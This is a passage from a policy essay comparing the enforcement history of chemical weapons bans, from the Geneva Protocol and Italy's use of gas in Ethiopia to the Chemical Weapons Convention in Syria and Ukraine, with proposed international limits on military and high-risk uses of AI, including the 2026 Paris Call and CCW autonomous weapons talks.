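| | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 |
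|---|---|---|
| What is banned | Use in war; for states with reservations, in effect only first use | Development, production, possession, transfer and use, including in retaliation; tear gas as a method of warfare |
| Who checks | Nobody | OPCW inspectors, starting from each state's own declaration |
| Who establishes violations | Nobody under the treaty; the UN Secretary-General can investigate since 1987 | The OPCW can investigate alleged use; its standing mandate to name perpetrators covers only Syria |
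| Who punishes | Nobody | Member states can suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures and refer grave cases to the UN |

Because the CWC bans possession, a state can violate it before using a weapon. Italy's gas depots broke no rule in 1935. Under the CWC, Italy would have had to declare and destroy the bombs, and hiding them would have been a breach months before the first attack. The CWC also applies outside war. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin. The OPCW's head replied that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon.

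Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, according to *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, and in July 2023 the OPCW certified that they had destroyed all of it. That is about 240 times the amount Mattioli thinks Italy used in the main phase of the Ethiopian war. This is the best evidence that the rule grew stronger, because giving up a stockpile is a much bigger sacrifice for a government than voting for a resolution. Destroying the stockpiles also removed the means of retaliation that had probably done the most to prevent gas warfare in the 1940s, so members now rely more on inspection and on one another's willingness to respond. However, the total covers only declared stockpiles, and Syria did not declare everything.

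### Syria after 2013

Syria joined the CWC under threat of attack. In August 2013 sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. UN inspectors, already in Syria under the Secretary-General's procedure, confirmed that sarin had been used. Under American and Russian pressure, Syria then agreed to join the treaty and give up its stocks. Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) recounts that it did so to avert air strikes. Syria surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the crisis was reinforcing the taboo month by month, since both sides denied using gas and Syria had joined the treaty.

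Events over the next few years weakened that argument. The OPCW's attribution team found in its first report, quoted in Al-Bab (2020), that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017. Two attacks used sarin, and in the other a helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder through a hospital roof. Together the attacks affected at least 106 people. In April 2018 a helicopter dropped chlorine on apartment buildings in Douma, killing 43 people whom investigators could name. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reports that after the OPCW published its finding on Douma, its director-general, Fernando Arias, said it was "up to the international community to take action".

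Great-power politics shaped both the investigations and the response. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of a joint UN–OPCW team that named perpetrators. The OPCW's members, none of whom has a veto, voted in 2018 to have the organisation name perpetrators in Syria itself. The United States bombed Syrian targets after a sarin attack in April 2017, and again, with Britain and France, after the Douma attack. In 2021, eight years after Syria joined the OPCW, members suspended its voting rights. No member had received such a sanction before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

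Inspectors established that Syria's declaration was incomplete, but they could not find everything while the government obstructed them. The obstruction ended after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Arias reported in March that inspectors had visited 20 locations within a year and received more than 50,000 pages of documents. More than 100 sites may have been involved in the programme. Inspectors still had problems even though the new government cooperated. They asked it to safeguard 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo, but when they arrived in January, officials said the cylinders had been taken to a scrapyard and destroyed.

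The new authorities corrected Syria's declaration in June 2026, and members restored its voting rights in July. The Syrian Network for Human Rights points out that 19 of 26 questions about the old programme were still unresolved, and that the 2021 decision had required Syria to complete its obligations first. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 hidden aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Restoring voting rights to a government that opens its sites is reasonable, but it shows how much discretion members have over penalties. Inspection gave members a reliable record of what Syria had done, but Syria opened its sites because of a change of government in which the OPCW had no part.

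### Tear gas in Ukraine

Russia's war in Ukraine tests the CWC against a permanent member of the Security Council. The main allegation concerns CS, a tear gas that the convention allows for policing but bans as a method of warfare. Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites Western intelligence findings that Russian troops used gas to drive Ukrainians out of trenches and then shot at them in the open. Tear gas used this way helps kill people even when the dose is not lethal.

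In May 2024 the OPCW called both sides' accusations insufficiently substantiated. Its laboratories have since found the tear gas CS in battlefield samples, and three technical visits had confirmed its presence by March 2026, but laboratory tests cannot show who fired it. In November 2026 Ukraine circulated the results of its own investigation, conducted with OPCW help, and blamed Russian forces for a grenade that a drone dropped into a trench in September 2024. Ukraine also says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022, a figure the laboratory findings cannot confirm. Russia denies using banned munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. Its envoy said the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*.

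This is much better evidence than the League had in April 1936. But the OPCW still cannot name the perpetrator on its own authority. Arias told members in March that extending the Syrian arrangement to another country would take a new decision, and that his staff could not act on their own initiative over allegations of chemical attacks in Sudan. In November 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. Russia cannot veto that step, so it depends on how many other members vote for it.

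Punishment is harder because Russia can veto any penalty in the Security Council. Other states have acted outside it. OPCW members declined to re-elect Russia to the organisation's Executive Council in 2023, and the United States and Britain sanctioned its chemical troops in 2024. But Russia, like Italy in December 1935, was already under much wider sanctions for its invasion, so those governments had less left to threaten over the gas.

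## What the precedent shows about bans on uses of AI

Some writers on AI policy look to the history of gas because chemical weapons, like AI, came out of civilian industry and most governments eventually gave them up. Some of them credit inspectors and institutions for the ban's success, while others credit the fear of retaliation. Neither protected Ethiopia, so the Italian case is a useful test of both explanations.

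### What writers on AI take from the history of gas

In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco, who works on military law at the University of Copenhagen, compares AI weapons with expanding bullets and poison gas. States banned expanding bullets in 1899, but many colonial powers argued that the ban covered only wars among European nations. The Geneva Protocol did not ban stockpiling gas. Trabucco thinks the Chemical Weapons Convention worked better because it had inspectors and because condemnation of chemical weapons was nearly universal, and she concludes that rules on new weapons need institutions able to enforce them. She does not mention Ethiopia, but the colonial powers' argument about bullets resembles Italy's claim that Ethiopia was unfit to rank as a civilised nation.

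Trabucco conflates inspection with enforcement. The OPCW is good at inspection, but its members took years to impose even a modest penalty on Syria.

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, draw a different lesson from a survey of arms control from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to modern treaties on cluster bombs. They argue that arms control can work without formal verification if states fear a response in kind and can observe whether their rivals comply. The Geneva Protocol is one of their examples of a treaty with no verification regime. Their history of poison gas goes from the 1925 treaty to the Second World War without mentioning Ethiopia.

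Ethiopia supports only half of this view. The Ethiopians could see that Italy was using gas, but they had no way to retaliate, and being seen did not stop Italy. Scharre and Lamberth allow for such cases. They write that states may use even a horrible weapon of little value when they don't fear a response, and they give the example of Bashar al-Assad gassing his own people. Ethiopia therefore fits their theory, but it also makes the Protocol weak evidence that a ban can work without inspectors, because the treaty worked best for countries that had gas of their own.

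In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers superhuman AI a threat to human survival, proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to limit the scale of AI training. The proposal centres on verification because the parties do not trust one another, and it relies heavily on tracking AI chips. This verification would give governments much better information than the League had, but they would still have to act on it.

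### Whether anyone would notice a violation

Mustard gas leaves burns that a doctor can photograph, and Haile Selassie complained to the League of Nations about a week after the first gas bombs fell. A forbidden use of AI may leave far less evidence. Trabucco points out that algorithms leave few physical traces, unlike chemical stockpiles, which inspectors could count and destroy. Scharre and Lamberth write that a "smart" bomb may look the same as a "dumb" one.

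A treaty requiring a person to approve every strike would be hard to verify, because the crater would look the same with or without that approval and the proof would be in the software and records of the suspected side. In Ukraine, laboratories can confirm that a soil sample contains tear gas but cannot tell who fired it. With autonomous weapons the problem would often be the reverse, since investigators might know whose drone it was but not whether it had broken the rule.

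Scharre and Lamberth suggest several ways around this, all with drawbacks:

- Inspectors could examine the software itself. But a state could update it as soon as they left, far more easily than it could build new missiles. Continuous monitoring, or limits built into the hardware, might eventually solve this. Until then they consider inspection a weak solution.
- A treaty could restrict things that outsiders can see, such as size, range or payload. If states feared swarms of small autonomous drones, they could ban all small armed drones, much as Cold War treaties limited whole classes of missile and not just the nuclear-armed ones. This would be easier to check, but armies in Ukraine now depend on small armed drones and would be very reluctant to give them up.
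- A treaty could regulate behaviour, for instance how an unmanned warship acts near other ships. This works only where other states can watch. An adversary probably could not see what part AI played in a country's nuclear command.

They also suggest restricting the chips on which AI runs, which would limit the capability as well as its use.

Better detection alone would not ensure that a ban is enforced, since the League failed to act even after the medical reports of April 1936. But poor evidence gives reluctant governments an excuse to wait, and a dispute over what a piece of software did would give them a better excuse than the League's members had.

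### Where to draw the line

A ban also has to make clear what it forbids. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple, complete bans tend to last, while rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances and forbid it in others tend to collapse in wartime, as the limits on submarines and bombing did. "No gas" is a simple rule, but they write that "no AI" would be like a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. A ban on all AI would cover even software that predicts when a truck needs repair. Trabucco notes that states have no agreed definition even for the narrower category of autonomous weapons.

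Governments can ban particular uses of AI without banning AI as a whole, just as they banned exploding bullets and poison gas without banning chemistry. Scharre and Lamberth give the ban on blinding lasers as a successful recent example. It covers only lasers meant to blind people permanently, so armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily. They advise that a ban on a new technology describe the weapon's purpose, because technical details soon go out of date.

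The history of gas supports that advice. The 1899 declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles. At Ypres in April 1915, German troops released 170 tons of chlorine from 5,730 canisters they opened by hand, and Germany then argued that the declaration did not apply. The Geneva Protocol's broader wording closed that gap, and Italy never argued that mustard gas dropped from aircraft fell outside it.

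The rule "no gas" was less clear than it sounds, since governments argued for decades about whether it covered tear gas and herbicides. But the ban clearly covered mustard gas, which is what mattered in Ethiopia. A ban on uses of AI could have a similarly clear core, such as a rule that no machine may decide to launch nuclear weapons, though that is one of the rules outsiders would find hardest to check. A ban on small armed drones would be easier to check, but it would also forbid many drones that are not autonomous.

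### What a violator would have to fear

The threat of retaliation could help enforce a ban between well-armed states. If one army lets its weapons choose their own targets, its enemy can do the same, so both may prefer to hold back. A government that expects to win an arms race in such weapons has less reason to hold back.

Many feared misuses of AI involve no such balance. A government that uses AI to hunt down dissidents is acting against people who have no comparable system, so they are in much the same position as the Ethiopians in 1935. Criminals who use a model to attack hospitals may have no territory or army to threaten. A company that loses control of its system has not decided to break a rule, so threatening a response in kind would be pointless.

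States need not respond to a violation in kind. In 2020, as Scharre and Lamberth recount, the United States cut off the Chinese company Huawei from advanced chips made in Taiwan by restricting the American equipment used to make them. A country that depends on imported chips is vulnerable to such controls, as Italy was to an oil embargo, but the League's members chose not to impose one. Export controls can also become less effective over time because they encourage the target to build its own industry.

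Scharre and Lamberth write that a state's own sense of what is acceptable can also restrain it. This may be enough for governments that would not have misused AI anyway. But weak or unarmed people have little reason to rely on it, given what happened to the Ethiopians and, a few years later, the Chinese.

### Banning the use or the capability

A ban on using a weapon leaves the capability in place, and Italy could lawfully keep depots of gas. But it had to ship its gas bombs to Africa before it could use them there. An armed drone that requires a person's approval to fire may need only a software update to fire without it, so a breach of a ban on the use of AI could come with even less warning than Italy's breach of the ban on the use of gas.

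Limits on training or computing power are closer to a possession ban, because a state would break the rule before it had done any harm. The main attraction of MIRI's approach is that chips are physical objects whose production depends on a few bottlenecks. Scharre and Lamberth were more cautious in 2022. They thought the supply of chips might become more or less concentrated, and that more efficient methods might reduce the computing power needed to train a given system. A fixed limit on computing power is the sort of technical detail they warn against, so the parties would have to keep revising it.

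The comparison with gas is also weaker here because mustard gas has almost no peaceful use, so states could destroy it, but they cannot destroy all their computers. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can handle some overlap between peaceful and military uses, since it allows industry to keep chemicals that have both and sends inspectors to chemical plants. But those inspectors look for known substances, whereas inspectors at a data centre would have to find out what its chips were computing while the owner tried to protect its trade secrets.

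In 1925, delegates objected that a ban on exporting war gases would let the producing countries keep the capability while others went without. Countries that cannot make advanced chips could raise the same objection to chip export controls alone. An agreement that also limited the chipmaking countries' own AI training would better answer this objection.

The biggest difference between gas and AI may be military value. Trabucco argues that efforts to ban a technology usually collapse once it becomes central to military power. Scharre and Lamberth also use military value to explain why states gave up chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which cause far more suffering. In Ethiopia, even the modest military advantage that gas offered was enough for Mussolini to break the treaty, so governments that expect AI to decide wars will be much more tempted to break a ban.

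A counter-argument is that a state has most to gain from limits when it fears what a rival might build. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to several limits on nuclear missiles despite their hostility. Scharre and Lamberth attribute this partly to how few countries had to agree. If a few countries control the most advanced AI, these agreements are a better model for limits on training than the Geneva Protocol, though they become a worse one as the technology spreads.

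### The Paris Call and the questions of 1935–36

The Ethiopian case suggests four questions about any such commitment: whether the forbidden act is clear, who establishes the facts, who has to respond, and what a violator loses. A recent example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The declaration stayed open to others, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine companies and nine governments, now including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta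 did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions.

The Call does not forbid any particular use of AI. Its clearest promise is that developers will have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. A company without one would clearly be in breach. But the text does not say what should trigger a shutdown, and, as Stanciuc reports, the signatories set no shared limits on risk. They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which means little in a country whose authorities have none. The Geneva Protocol was much stronger on this point, because everyone in 1935 knew that it forbade dropping mustard gas on an enemy's soldiers.

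The Call does more than the Protocol did to bring facts to light. Signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents, and governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers could matter a great deal, because the people most likely to know about a hidden breach work for the company concerned. The promise of outside testing is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could refuse an evaluator and plausibly say that it had kept its word, and no body has the job of deciding whether it had.

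The published versions even differ on whether they mention verification. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the host's own text, lists it among the areas that need immediate results, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version does not. This may just be a late edit, and the main commitments do not depend on it.

The Call does not require anyone to respond to a breach, and it sets no penalty for one. The signatories want alert systems that would help them respond together to emerging threats, but they agree only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help. A violator would risk embarrassment, and perhaps action under existing national laws. The governments accept that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, but they do not promise to pass any legislation. According to Stanciuc, the French AI safety group CeSIA said that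 the declaration lacks means of enforcement.

It is fair to criticize the Paris Call for lacking legal force, but its worst problem is that its signatories have not agreed on what they are supposed to control. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success, and they point to the Australia Group, whose informal export controls states have followed. Members of that group know what they are supposed to control. The signatories of the Paris Call could make it more useful without a treaty by agreeing on which levels of risk must stop a training run and who may inspect a company that says it has stayed below them. Even then, it would not bind the United States, China, Google or Meta.

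### Autonomous weapons after the November 2026 conference

Governments have been discussing a ban on some autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, including the one on blinding lasers. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible agreement. Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year.

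Elmer Schialer of Peru, the diplomat due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable, with 15 days of talks in each of 2027 and 2028. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on 29 October. He took the vote as a sign of broad support for international controls on AI weapons. But such a vote commits a government to very little, as the 1966 vote on the Geneva Protocol showed.

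The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. About 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Chronicle.lu. All 128 parties had to agree, and Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The parties promised to work on an international instrument over the next two years but left open whether it will be binding. They settled on the word "elaborate" because some countries would not accept "negotiate", as the conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

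The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026), far more outspoken than it was in 1936, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both have a point, since states now have a deadline of sorts but have not yet agreed to forbid anything.

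Thöni expects the next two years to establish which weapons international law already prohibits and which ones states may keep under regulation. This division is sensible, but it could produce the kind of complicated wartime rules that Scharre and Lamberth found least likely to last, so the outright prohibitions will need to be short and clear.

Chronicle.lu reports that some observers and former military officials say states should be ready to consider a new process outside the current UN framework. Supporters of binding rules could then agree on a stronger text without facing a Russian or American veto. But a treaty made this way would probably not bind some of the countries most able to build the weapons. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who doubts that a ban can count as a success if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. The Geneva Protocol offers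 some support for going ahead anyway, since the United States pledged no first use of gas decades before it ratified the treaty, although its enemies also had gas when it made that pledge.
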